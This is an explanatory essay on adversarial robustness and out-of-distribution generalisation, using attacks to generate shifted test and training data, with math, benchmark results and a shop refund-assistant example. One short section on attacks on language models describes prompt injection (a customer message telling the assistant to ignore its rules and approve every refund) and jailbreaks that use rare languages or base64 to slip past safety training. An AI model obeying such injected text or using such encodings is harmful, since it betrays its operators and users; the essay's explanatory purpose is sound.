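# Using adversarial attacks to generate out-of-distribution inputs, and defending models against both

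## What are adversarial inputs and out-of-distribution inputs?

A machine-learning model usually performs well on new inputs that resemble its training examples, but it may perform badly on inputs that do not. Research on out-of-distribution generalisation deals with inputs that are unfamiliar because the world has changed or new people have started using the system, while research on adversarial robustness deals with inputs that someone has searched for because the model gets them wrong. The search algorithms, called attacks, can also supply unfamiliar data for testing and training. A model in public use has to handle both kinds of input at the same time.

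An online shop might use a language model as an assistant that reads customers' messages and must recognise refund requests. The assistant opens a refund case for each request it recognises, and customers whose requests it misses are left waiting.

### The training distribution and natural shift

A model's training distribution is the source of its training examples, including how often each kind of example occurs. For the shop, it might be last year's messages from the web form, which were mostly short and mostly from households, with about one in twenty requesting a refund. The definition includes frequencies because a model learns how common each kind of example is, as well as which kinds exist.

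A natural shift is a change in the inputs that arises without anyone trying to make the model fail. One kind is a change in style or source. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, includes a tumour-detection task in which the model is trained on tissue slides from some hospitals and tested on slides from a different one. Hospitals stain and collect tissue differently, so the new slides look different even where the disease is the same. The shop would face this kind of shift if it opened a phone line and the assistant began reading transcripts of calls.

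In another kind of shift every group is already familiar and only the proportions change. Koh and colleagues treat the data as a mixture of groups:

$$P^{\text{train}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{train}}P_d \qquad\qquad P^{\text{test}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{test}}P_d$$

Here $P_d$ is the distribution of inputs from group $d$, and $q_d$ is that group's share of the whole. In one of their examples, a model that classifies land use from satellite images was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of images from Africa. If Africa's share rises, average accuracy falls, even though no new kind of image appears. The frequency of each correct answer can also change, which *Change is Hard* (2023) lists separately as class imbalance. For example, after a product recall, half of the shop's messages might be refund requests.

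The remaining kind is a broken correlation. A spurious feature is a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) gives the example of CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which a model must tell whether the person's hair is blond. Very few of the blond people in it are men, so models typically learn to treat being a man as evidence against blond hair, and they misclassify blond men. Suppose the shop's old web form required an order number only for refunds. The assistant could learn to look for the number, and it would start to miss refund requests once the shop dropped that field.

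*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) uses nearly the same three categories and argues that any shift involving a label and one other attribute can be described as a combination of them. New sources and changed proportions alter how often each value of the attribute occurs, while a broken correlation alters how the label depends on the attribute. The argument rests on the assumption that a given combination of label and attribute always produces inputs in the same way. A shop that began to count requests for store credit as refund requests would violate this assumption, because the same words would now have a different correct label.

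Distribution shifts can also occur together. For example, photographs from a new wildlife camera show both a new place and a different mix of animals. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100,000 models in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* and found that combined shifts usually harmed performance more than single ones, though when a hard shift was combined with easier ones, the hard shift alone tended to determine the difficulty.

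Out-of-distribution inputs can hurt even language models, despite their broad training data. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) sorted real English prompts to OpenAI's models by date, type of user and place. They then fine-tuned small language models (7 to 14 billion parameters) in pairs. One model in each pair was trained on prompts from an earlier period, another user group or another place, and the other on prompts that matched the test. A judge model compared their answers, and the mismatched model lost 73% of the comparisons on average. This is how often it lost, not how far its accuracy fell. For shifts in time, it lost 44% and won 37%, while for shifts in user group or place it lost about 88% and won 1 or 2%. The shift in time probably looks mild in part because the matched model's training data ran from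 the start of the collection up to the test month, so it included the earlier months too.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is absent from the training distribution or very rare in it. "Very rare" has no agreed threshold, and Koh and colleagues note that a group may be so rare in the training data that a case doesn't fit cleanly into either of their two categories of distribution shift. A distribution can also shift without producing any OOD inputs. For example, refund requests might become more common after a product recall, even if each one reads just like last year's.

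### Adversarial inputs and threat models

An adversarial input is one found by searching for inputs on which a model fails. The search normally starts from an ordinary input that the model handles correctly and looks for a change to it that changes the model's answer. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes two common versions of this search for images. One looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier give a different answer, and the other looks for the most harmful change within a fixed size limit.

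On images, the search can follow the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel slightly to raise the model's error. The attack makes those changes, brings the image back within the limit if it has changed too much, and repeats. Text can't be changed by tiny amounts, so an attack on it has to swap, add or delete characters and words and keep the edits that raise the model's error most.

Whether an attack counts depends on the threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, what the attacker knows and what qualifies as success. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes white-box attacks, where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, where the attacker has little or none and may only be able to send queries and see the replies. For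 the shop, a threat model might let the attacker reword a message freely as long as it still asks for a refund, allow a hundred queries, and count a success whenever the assistant misses the request. The attack success rate is the share of test messages for which the attack makes the assistant miss the request.

The changed input must still ask for a refund, because if the search turns "refund my kettle" into "admire my kettle", the assistant is right not to open a refund case. A generated input is valid if it is meaningful and the answer assigned to it is correct. For text, limiting the number of changed letters can't guarantee this.

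### Average loss and worst-case loss

Both problems have a standard measure. Write $x$ for a message, $y$ for its right answer, $\theta$ for the model's parameters, and $L(\theta,x,y)$ for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Under a shifted distribution $Q$, the quantity of interest is the average loss:

$$R_{\text{shift}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

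Under attack it is the largest loss within a permitted set $S(x)$ around each input, averaged over the training distribution $P$:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)}L(\theta,x',y)\Big]$$

The second formula follows *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which defines it for small changes added to images. For the shop, $S(x)$ would be the set of rewordings that the threat model allows. The average loss depends on how often each message appears in $Q$. The worst-case loss does not depend on how likely a rewording is, so one disastrous version in $S(x)$ counts in full even if no customer would ever write it.

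A model's error rate can depend heavily on how its inputs are chosen. In a made-up example, an assistant receives 100 refund requests, each of which can be rewritten using any of 1,000 rules, such as "drop the last letter" or "replace *refund* with *reimburse*". Exactly one rule makes the assistant miss each request, and it is a different rule for every request. If the rule for each request is picked at random, the expected error rate is 0.1%. If an attacker must apply the same rule to all the requests, the highest error rate they can cause is 1%. If they can pick a separate rule for each request, they can raise it to 100%.

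Some inputs fall between the two categories. *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (2024) studies attackers who must choose their transformations before they see any test input. Its examples include a fixed printed patch that fools image classifiers and a fixed string that works as an attack on language models. Such an attack closely resembles a distribution shift because it changes every input in the same way. The two problems are also connected mathematically. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) uses a model's behaviour in small regions around its data points to bound its error under a shifted distribution, if the size of the shift is known. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model for the worst case over all distributions within a set distance of the training distribution.

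Image classifiers behave somewhat like the invented shop. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that random noise has to be very strong before it fools most neural networks, but that a search finds a tiny change that fools them for virtually any image.

### An input can be adversarial, OOD, both or neither

An input can be adversarial, out-of-distribution (OOD), both or neither, because "adversarial" describes how the input came about and "OOD" describes where it lies relative to the training data. Assume that last year's messages contained many typing errors but no Scots.

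| Message to the assistant | Origin | Adversarial? | OOD? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I wnat my money back for the kettle" | A customer typed in a hurry | No | No |
| "Gonnae gie us ma money back fur thon kettle" | A customer wrote in Scots | No | Yes |
| "Kindly return what I paid for the kettle" | A search tried ordinary rewordings until the assistant missed one | Yes | No |
| "Refund my kettle }] zx;; thereof" | A search added odd characters until the assistant missed the request | Yes | Yes |

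The entries depend on the training data. If the shop had run a spell-checker over last year's messages before training, the hurried message would be OOD. An OOD input doesn't have to cause a failure, since the assistant may handle Scots well. A customer could also type the exact words in the third row without intending an attack, and they would then be an ordinary message that the model gets wrong. Vassilev and colleagues write that adversarial examples may come from inside or outside the training distribution.

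### Adversarial training

The best-known defence puts the attack inside the training process. Adversarial training means training a model on inputs that an attack has found against it, and Mądry and colleagues express it as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)}L(\theta,x',y)\Big]$$

The maximum is an inner search through the permitted rewordings of each message in a batch for the one on which the current assistant has the highest loss. The minimum is an outer update, an ordinary training step that adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on those rewordings, using the original correct answers. The search then starts again because the adjusted model has different weaknesses.

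A low value of this objective would guarantee that no permitted change does much harm, but only if the inner search finds the worst change, which in practice it may not. Mądry and colleagues restarted their gradient search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the resulting losses clustered tightly, which suggests that other gradient methods would not find much worse changes. Their models kept more than 89% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried on handwritten digits, but only 46% on small colour photographs. This evidence comes from changes to pixels and may not apply to a search through rewordings.

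The method has two known drawbacks. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that the extra computation can be up to fifty times that of standard training, and that robustness to one type of change may not bring robustness to another. For example, an assistant trained on inputs with swapped letters may still fail on inputs with swapped words.

### Generalisation and detection

The assistant could handle the message in Scots acceptably in two ways. It might recognise the refund request anyway, which would be OOD generalisation (giving the right answer on OOD inputs). Or it might notice that the message is unlike anything in its training data and pass it to a human colleague. This would be OOD detection, which means recognising that an input is OOD so that the system can reject or refer it. A model may be good at one and poor at the other. A detector that flags every message in Scots protects the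 shop from mistakes, but Scots speakers get slower service.

OOD detection doesn't stop every attack either. The polite rewording in the table is ordinary English, so a detector that looks for unfamiliar text can't be expected to stop it. Vassilev and colleagues call OOD detection an important challenge in its own right and cite a proof that any detector's performance is limited when familiar and unfamiliar data overlap.

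### Attacks on language models

Jailbreaks and prompt injection are two attacks on language models. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get around the restrictions on a model's output, such as its refusal to help with something harmful. Prompt injection exploits the way an application joins untrusted text to its trusted instructions. For example, a customer's message might tell a shop's assistant to ignore its rules and approve every refund.

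Some jailbreaks work because they are OOD for a model's safety training, though not for the text it first learned from. A language model first learns from a vast body of text, then goes through safety training on a much narrower set of conversations. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that translate a harmful request into a less common language or encode it in base64, a scheme that represents data as letters and digits. The model has seen enough such text to understand the request, but its safety training may not have included any. Whether an input is OOD for a language model therefore depends on which stage of training is meant.

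### Why reuse attacks?

Developers most need shifted data before they deploy a system, when such data are scarce. The shop, for example, has no transcripts from a phone line it has not opened yet. Koh and colleagues observe that it is often infeasible to collect a training set that covers every setting of interest.

Random sampling also misses rare failures. Suppose that one message in 10,000 makes the assistant fail. A test on 1,000 randomly chosen messages has about a 90% chance of including none of these, but a shop that receives 50,000 messages a day will get about five of them daily. An adversarial attack searches for these messages directly. People use red teaming, in which people or models deliberately try to make a system fail, for the same reason.

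Researchers already group work on adversarial inputs with work on out-of-distribution inputs. *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence* (Zha, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) lists both generating adversarial samples and generating samples with distribution shift as ways to build test data. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), a doctoral dissertation, addresses small perturbations, distribution shifts and jailbreaks in turn as robustness problems.

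An attack generator is an attack algorithm used to produce test or training data. To make an attack useful as a generator, we have to change the permitted set $S(x)$. A security tester might let $S(x)$ contain every string within three letters of the original. Someone preparing the shop's assistant for new customers would want $S(x)$ to contain the ways those customers might really ask for a refund, but that set is much harder to define.

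## How does an attack become a generator of shifted data?

The permitted set $S(x)$ is only one of the settings that determine what an attack produces. Every attack has four parts that a developer can change separately. The objective scores each candidate input, for example by the model's loss on it. The search method picks which candidates to try next. The limit on change sets which edits the attack may make and how many. The validity check rejects candidates that have become meaningless or whose correct answer has changed.

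*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) uses almost the same division to describe 16 published attacks on text models, and provides a software library in which users can recombine the pieces. It lists the available edits separately, and its "constraints" include both upper limits, such as a maximum number of changed words, and validity checks, such as a grammar checker. One of the attacks, TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms. When it changed "Perfect performance by the actor" to "Spotless performance by the actor", a classifier's prediction for the review went from positive with 99% confidence to negative with 100% confidence.

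### What each part does to the data

The limit on change has the most visible effect. DeepWordBug inserts, deletes, swaps and replaces characters, so it would produce messages to the shop with typing errors ("I want a refnud"). TextFooler would produce rewordings ("I want a reimbursement"). Morpheus changes only inflections, such as tense and number, so it would produce odd grammar ("I wants a refund").

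The attack's objective determines which failures the data represent. If any missed refund request counts as a success, the attack will produce messages that the assistant mistakes for many other kinds of request. If the assistant must mistake the request for a delivery query, the messages will drift towards words about parcels and dates. Whether the attack maximises the loss or the number of wrong answers also matters. An attack that maximises loss may keep changing a message that the assistant already misses, raising the loss without adding an error. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) therefore studies the share of wrong answers directly.

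A search that stops at its first success produces messages that only just make the model fail, and these tend to stay close to the original. A search that continues until the loss stops rising produces stranger messages. Without a search, the developer applies random edits, which is ordinary data augmentation. Morris and colleagues offer this as a separate tool that reuses an attack's edits and constraints but not its objective. Random edits become inefficient when a transformation has many parameters. Luo, Mobahi and Bengio (2020) point out in *Data Augmentation via Structured Adversarial Perturbations* that random sampling cannot cover such transformations, while an attack calculates a single change that raises the loss as much as possible.

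A weak validity check lets mislabeled examples into the data. For example, the message "admire my kettle" would enter the shop's training set labeled "refund request".

### An attack defines a distribution

An attack on one message gives one altered message. If the shop runs the attack on every training message, the altered messages follow a distribution of their own. Mathematicians call this a pushforward. Cheng, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift*, give the example of adding a fixed amount to every past figure for customer demand, which produces a distribution of higher demand. If $T$ is the rule that turns each original into its altered version, the new distribution is

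$$Q=T_{\#}P,$$

which means: draw $x$ from $P$, then output $T(x)$. Suppose that 2% of the shop's messages read "Refund my kettle" and 1% read "Refund the kettle", and that the attack turns both, and nothing else, into "Reimburse the kettle". That sentence then makes up 3% of $Q$, even if no customer has ever written it.

Each altered message keeps its original label, so if one message in twenty was a refund request before the attack, one in twenty still is. Such an attack can therefore imitate a new style of writing, or break a correlation by deleting order numbers, but it can't imitate the rise in refund requests after a product recall. The shop would have to change how often it draws each message to produce that rise.

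Two attacks usually define two different distributions, even when they start from the same data. Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues tested this in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* (2022) using CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They altered the photographs with nine attacks, some of them the same algorithm with different settings, and trained an image classifier to tell which attack had produced each picture. It identified the attack correctly for 45.1% of new pictures, compared with 11% for guessing. It had trouble with two of the nine attacks. One often stopped early and left the photograph almost unchanged, so there was little to recognise. The classifier confused the other with a similar attack, but a classifier trained on just those two could separate them.

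Ibrahim and colleagues say the differences may arise because the attacks measure the size of a change differently, maximise different losses, or run with different limits and numbers of steps. Morris and colleagues measured how much robustness carries over from one attack to another. Training a small sentiment classifier on DeepWordBug's typing errors raised its accuracy under that attack from 23% to 45%, but under TextFooler's synonyms only from 2% to 13%.

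The distribution also depends on the model under attack, so $T$ changes with every training update. Attacked messages that the shop saved last month, for example, reflect the weaknesses the assistant had then. Morris and colleagues therefore train on an attacked copy of the dataset that they regenerate from time to time.

### The worst distribution comes from separate searches

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) looks for the worst distribution. For one way of measuring distance between distributions, this search is the same as an attack's search for the worst version of one input, although it seems much harder.

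The Wasserstein distance is the lowest cost of moving one distribution onto another, as if each were a pile of sand. Write $z_0$ for an original example, $z$ for the place it moves to, and $c(z,z_0)$ for the cost of the move. Then

$$W_c(Q,P)=\inf_{M}\;\mathbb{E}_{(z_0,z)\sim M}\big[c(z,z_0)\big],$$

where $M$ runs over all plans for moving $P$ onto $Q$. Unlike distances that work by reweighting examples already in the data, this one allows for inputs that never occurred in training. A reweighting could describe the shop's product recall, but only a distance that lets examples move could describe its first messages in Scots.

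Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replace the fixed limit on distance with a price. The adversary may pick any distribution $Q$, but pays a penalty $\gamma$ for each unit of Wasserstein distance:

$$\sup_{Q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,z)\big]-\gamma\,W_c(Q,P)\Big\}$$

No computer can try every distribution. But choosing a distribution, together with a plan for reaching it, amounts to choosing a destination for each original example. The average loss under $Q$ is the average loss at the destinations, and the distance is the average cost of the moves. No rule ties one example's destination to another's, so the best plan sends each example to whichever place is best for it alone:

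$$\mathbb{E}_{z_0\sim P}\Big[\sup_{z}\big\{L(\theta,z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\}\Big]$$

The expression inside the brackets is an attack on a single example, with a penalty for distance instead of a hard limit. Running it on every training example gives the worst-case distribution. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues uses a hard limit, so every example may move up to the same distance. A limit on the Wasserstein distance restricts only the average movement, so one example may move far if others don't move.

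#### A worked example

Take points in a plane, a loss of $-w\cdot z$ with $w=(3,4)$, a cost of half the squared distance, and a penalty of 10. For each starting point $z_0$, the search maximises

$$-w\cdot z-\tfrac{10}{2}\lVert z-z_0\rVert^2 .$$

At the maximum the derivative is zero, so $-w-10(z-z_0)=0$ and

$$z-z_0=-\tfrac{w}{10}=(-0.3,\,-0.4).$$

The loss rises by $3\times0.3+4\times0.4=2.5$. The squared distance is $0.09+0.16=0.25$, so the cost is 0.125. Multiplying the cost by the penalty of 10 gives 1.25, so the net gain is $2.5-1.25=1.25$. The move doesn't depend on the starting point, so the worst distribution is the original one shifted by $(-0.3,-0.4)$. Doubling the penalty to 20 halves both the move and the rise in loss.

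The penalty also corresponds to a limit on distance. Sinha and colleagues prove that the worst loss within a distance $\rho$ is the minimum, over all penalties $\gamma$, of $\gamma\rho$ plus the penalised result. With $\rho=0.125$, the rise in loss is the minimum of $0.125\gamma+12.5/\gamma$. This minimum occurs at $\gamma=10$ and is 2.5, the same rise as before.

If the loss is curved, different points move by different amounts. Suppose the points lie on a line, the loss is $z^2$ and the penalty coefficient is 4. The point at 1 moves to 2 and the point at 3 moves to 6, so the distribution stretches. If the coefficient is below 2, the loss grows faster than the penalty and the search diverges.

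The same problem limits the theory for neural networks. Sinha and colleagues need the penalty to be larger than a bound on how quickly the loss's gradient can change. The search then has a single peak, and following the gradient leads to it. A smaller penalty allows larger shifts but removes the guarantee. They prove that finding the worst change is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, a very common component, so no efficient method is likely to find it in every case. They claim only "small to moderate" robustness, which is enough for changes too slight to see but probably not for a shop that moves from typed messages to phone transcripts.

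The cost can also replace the other limits, because making a change infinitely costly rules it out. Sinha and colleagues use an infinite cost to forbid changes to the label, and suggest using one to confine an attack to a small region of an image.

### Adversarial data augmentation

In *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018) applied the penalised search to larger changes. They wanted a model trained on only one source of data, such as street scenes from one city in one season, to work on sources that nobody had sampled yet.

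Their main alteration was to the distance. Adding colour to a grey image changes almost every pixel but leaves its meaning alone, so a limit on pixel changes would rule it out. Volpi and colleagues instead measure distance in the network's last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which the network computes its final answer. Write $g(x)$ for that list. The cost of changing image $x$ with label $y$ into image $x'$ with label $y'$ is

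$$c_\theta=\tfrac12\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert^2+\infty\cdot\mathbf{1}\{y\neq y'\}.$$

The second term becomes infinite if the label changes. But $y'$ is just the label that the program stores with the new image, and the search never changes it, so in practice the method doesn't check that a drawing of a 7 still looks like a 7. Peng, Qiao and Zhao (2021) use the same term in *Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source* and write that they assume the label stays correct if the steps are small enough.

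In the experiment on digits, the procedure ran as follows:

1. Train the network for 100 updates on the current dataset.
2. Draw 10,000 images from that dataset and copy them.
3. Change each copy in 15 steps, each of which follows the gradient of the loss minus the distance penalty.
4. Add the changed copies to the dataset with their original labels.
5. Repeat the first four steps for the chosen number of rounds, then train on everything.

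After four rounds, the dataset has grown from 10,000 images to 50,000. A later round can start from images that an earlier round changed, so the data can move further from the source than one round would take it. The original images stay in the dataset, whereas the adversarial training described earlier replaces each batch with its attacked version.

Volpi and colleagues trained on MNIST, a collection of plain handwritten digits, and tested on four other collections. These are the results for a penalty of 1 and four rounds:

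| Test images | Ordinary training | With added examples |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers in photographs (SVHN) | 28.3% | 33.5% |
| MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds (MNIST-M) | 54.8% | 58.4% |
| Computer-generated digits (SYN) | 40.6% | 44.1% |
| Handwritten digits from US post (USPS) | 78.9% | 76.8% |

The gains were modest, and the network still misread two out of three house numbers. It also got worse on postal digits, which most resemble the training data. Volpi and colleagues explain that their search optimises for the worst case, so it never explores the region where the postal digits lie.

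Raising the penalty from one millionth to ten thousand hardly affected accuracy on house numbers, which stayed between 30% and 35% with four rounds. Volpi and colleagues welcome this because a developer with no data from the new source can't tune the penalty. But it also suggests that something other than the penalty limited the changes, and that may have been the cap of 15 steps. If so, the link with DRO explains the method's origin better than its results. The smallest penalties are probably also well outside the range that the theory covers.

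The street scenes came from SYNTHIA, a set of computer-generated images. The network had to assign each pixel to a category such as road or car, and its score measured the overlap between predicted and true regions on a scale from 0 to 100. Each network was trained on one place under one condition. When the training images showed a highway at night, adding generated examples improved the score on all ten test sets, including a rise from 13.2 to 22.9 on a New York-like city in spring. Volpi and colleagues think that a network trained only on night scenes becomes strongly biased towards darkness, and that the generated images weaken this bias. When the training images showed the New York-like city in spring, the method lowered the score on nine of the ten test sets, perhaps because bright, varied scenes left less bias to correct. These networks are old and small by 2026 standards, so the experiments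 are mainly of historical interest, but later research tried to fix the weaknesses they exposed.

### Larger changes and named transformations

Qiao, Zhao and Peng (2020), in *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization*, argued that the penalty on distance in the hidden layer kept the new images too close to the source. They added an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on the source data rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so its error works as a rough OOD detector. The attack maximises

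$$L_{\text{task}}-\alpha\,L_{\text{const}}+\beta\,L_{\text{relax}},$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the classifier's loss, $L_{\text{const}}$ is the distance in the hidden layer and $L_{\text{relax}}$ is the autoencoder's error. In effect, the search looks for images that are unfamiliar as pictures but still look similar to the classifier's last layers.

Qiao and colleagues also train a single network, whereas Volpi and colleagues trained several with different penalties and used the most confident one for each test image. At each step, Qiao and colleagues make a trial update on the source data and measure the updated network's loss on the generated images. They then adjust the original network to reduce both this loss and the loss on the source data. This favours updates on familiar data that also help on unfamiliar data.

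An attack can also search over structured changes instead of pixels. Luo and colleagues observe that raw adversarial changes look unstructured and seldom resemble a natural transformation, so they project the gradient onto a space of structured changes and pick the change that raises the loss most.

*AdvST* (Zheng, Huai and Zhang, 2023) searches over the settings of 12 familiar image operations, such as rotation and shifts. For each image, the method randomly picks a combination of up to three operations and follows the gradient to the settings that raise the loss most, with a penalty on distance in the hidden layer. This attack may adjust only a few numbers, such as an angle and a brightness, whereas an attack on pixels adjusts thousands. Zheng and colleagues prove that the link with DRO still holds, in that the worst distribution the operations can produce again comes from a separate search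 for each image.

They compared their method with that of Volpi and colleagues, and with RandAugment, which applies transformations at random without searching for failures:

| Training and test data | Volpi and colleagues | Random transformations | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, then four other collections | 54.6% | 66.4% | 80.1% |
| Photographs, then art, cartoons and sketches (PACS) | 37.8% | 44.6% | 64.1% |
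| Photographs, then five other styles with 345 kinds of object (DomainNet) | 24.3% | 26.3% | 27.1% |

On all three benchmarks, random transformations did better than a search over pixels. This suggests that the choice of permitted changes matters more than how hard the attack searches among them. Zheng and colleagues' own ablation, which removes parts of a variant of their method one at a time, points the same way. On digits, the variant scored 59.3% without the named operations and 77.0% with them, and further terms in the training loss brought it to 80.0%. It does not show how well the same 12 operations would have done with random settings, so the value of the search itself is uncertain. On the hardest benchmark, the search beat random transformations by less than one percentage point. (Wider evidence on whether such training helps with natural shifts comes later.)

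The named operations also bring in human knowledge. People include rotation and colour because photographs vary in those ways. A list for the shop's assistant might include "drop the greeting" and "describe the fault before asking for money", and someone who knows how customers write would have to compile it.

### The approach in 2025 and 2026

Adversarial augmentation is still in use. *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) lists it as one of three current approaches, alongside standard augmentation and generative models, which learn from existing images to create new ones. Papers also still criticise it for making only small changes. *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization* (2025) says the changes are often only localised, and tries to explore more widely by controlling, during training, how sensitive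 the model is to small disturbances. *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) calls the approach highly effective but notes that it can't reach styles far from the source.

DRO research has moved from searching separately for each shifted input to training a network that generates them. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, point out that searching from each example is reliable only for small moves and must be repeated for every new input. Neither limit matters in the worked example above, because anyone can subtract 0.3 and 0.4 from a new point. The rule for a real classifier is complicated, so they train a second neural network to carry it out. Their algorithm moves the training examples towards higher loss and updates the classifier in the same loop, while the second network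 learns to reproduce the moves. In their tests on simulated data, handwritten digits and small photographs, this network could then transform examples it had not seen in training. For large shifts, their proof guarantees only that the algorithm settles, and the distribution it settles on may not be the worst one.

Other researchers use the worst distribution as a test instead of as training data. *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (2026) proposes tests such as raising applicants' debt-to-income ratio in a credit model, or making the patients in a diagnostic model older, while a limit on Wasserstein distance keeps the rest of the data plausible. A person picks the kind of shift, and the algorithm works out the rest. Choosing the size of the limit still takes judgement. *Assured autonomy* (2025), which covers AI systems in operations such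 as supply and planning, recommends basing it on past periods of stress. The shop could measure how much its messages changed during the last Christmas rush, but it has no such record for a phone line it hasn't opened.

### The search follows the current model

All these methods that follow the model's gradient share a limit that a larger budget doesn't remove. In the method of Volpi and colleagues, the search changes an image $x$, which began as $x_0$, in the direction

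$$J_g(x)^{\top}\Big[\nabla_g L-\gamma\big(g(x)-g(x_0)\big)\Big],$$

where $J_g(x)$ records how the last hidden layer responds to small changes in the image. If a change has no effect on that layer, $J_g(x)$ is zero in its direction, and so is the step. The search will never make that change, however common it may be in real images.

The search also makes little progress on examples that the model already classifies correctly with high confidence. Volpi and colleagues' proof implies that, for large penalties, the net gain from attacking an example is roughly the squared length of the loss gradient divided by $2\gamma$, which is $25/20=1.25$ in the worked example. For a standard classifier, that gradient shrinks towards zero as the predicted probability of the right answer approaches 1. The generated data therefore change most where the model is already unsure or wrong. Zheng and colleagues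 partly avoid this by picking the operations at random, independently of the model.

Targeting the model's weaknesses is an advantage when testing one particular system. *Assured autonomy* recommends this kind of generator because it searches for failures that damage the system in use, rather than for extreme cases in general. Natural shift, however, does not depend on the model's weaknesses.

A search can safely miss a change that never affects the model's answer. The problem is changes that do nothing at first but cause a failure later. Suppose the shop's assistant reads only the first 200 words of a message. If a search adds one sentence at a time before the refund request, the first sentence doesn't change the loss, so the search discards it and tries something else. But if a customer spends the first 200 words on the history of the kettle before asking for a refund, the assistant will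 miss the request.

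## How can an attack produce realistic changes to images and simulated environments?

An attack can search over a description of a scene instead of over pixels. Suppose the shop lets customers attach photographs of faulty products, and a vision model has to identify the product in each one. Customers will photograph their kettles from odd angles, in dim kitchens and next to other objects. A description of the scene can represent a twenty-degree turn of the kettle as a single number, even though the turn changes thousands of pixels.

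Let $w$ be the description, $G$ a program that turns it into an image, and $W$ the set of permitted descriptions. The attack then looks for

$$\max_{w\in W} L\big(\theta,G(w),y\big).$$

The permitted set $S(x)$ is now the set of images that $G$ can make from $W$. Researchers have used renderers, neural image generators and text-guided diffusion models as $G$. These differ most in how reliably $y$ remains the right answer for the images they make.

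### Searching poses and lighting in a renderer

A renderer computes an image from a 3D model, as a video game does. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) bought 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus, and searched over three variables for the object's position and three for its rotation. They never changed an object's shape or surface, so the school bus remained a school bus in every pose.

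Alcorn and colleagues tried to maximize the classifier's confidence in a chosen wrong answer. Most renderers supply no gradient, so the team estimated one by moving each of the renderer's input numbers slightly up and down, rendering both images and comparing the losses. This takes two renderings per number, which is practical for a handful of numbers but not for the hundreds of thousands of values in an image. The search reached the chosen wrong answer in a median of 92% of trials, compared with 78% for random search.

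Their best-known result came from random poses, without a search for ones that fool the classifier. Inception-v3, an image classifier from Google, was right on 83% of renderings from common viewpoints, but it recognised the median object in only 3.09% of random poses. Accuracy stayed low in bright, medium and dark light. The random poses include upside-down buses and buses far from the camera, so the result doesn't imply that the classifier would fail on 97% of real photographs. AlexNet, an older classifier, misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence, but this is weaker evidence that attacks transfer between classifiers than it looks, because AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses.

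In *MAPS*, Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) first searched for successes instead of failures. For each of 2,618 3D models, they adjusted nine variables for the camera, light and background until a classifier recognised the object, which showed that a later failure would not simply be due to a bad 3D model. They then rendered 5,000 random scenes for each object they tested and measured which variables reduced the classifier's margin, meaning the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any wrong one. Camera distance and elevation were among the three strongest influences for all 20 classifiers. A search for failures can focus on such variables. *LychSim* (2026), for example, includes a search that moves a camera around an object to find viewpoints from which a model outlines the object badly.

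*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin and Friedl, 2026) tests current vision-language models, which answer questions about images, in the same way at the carmaker BMW. The system renders car interiors and varies settings such as the driver's build and expression, the seat belt, the luggage, a child seat and the lighting. A genetic algorithm keeps the scenes that cause the most errors, changes single settings or combines two scenes, and tests the results. It also favors scenes that differ from earlier ones. The settings determine the right answers, so if the program has fastened the belt, the answer to "Is the belt on?" is yes.

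The models answered 12 questions per scene, with safety questions weighted more heavily. The table shows the share of scenes that counted as failures, first if any answer was wrong and then only if the weighted score fell to about 0.8 out of 1.

| Model | Any error: search | Any error: random | Low score: search | Low score: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 88.2% | 71.7% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
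| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 60.0% | 38.2% | 15.2% | 1.5% |
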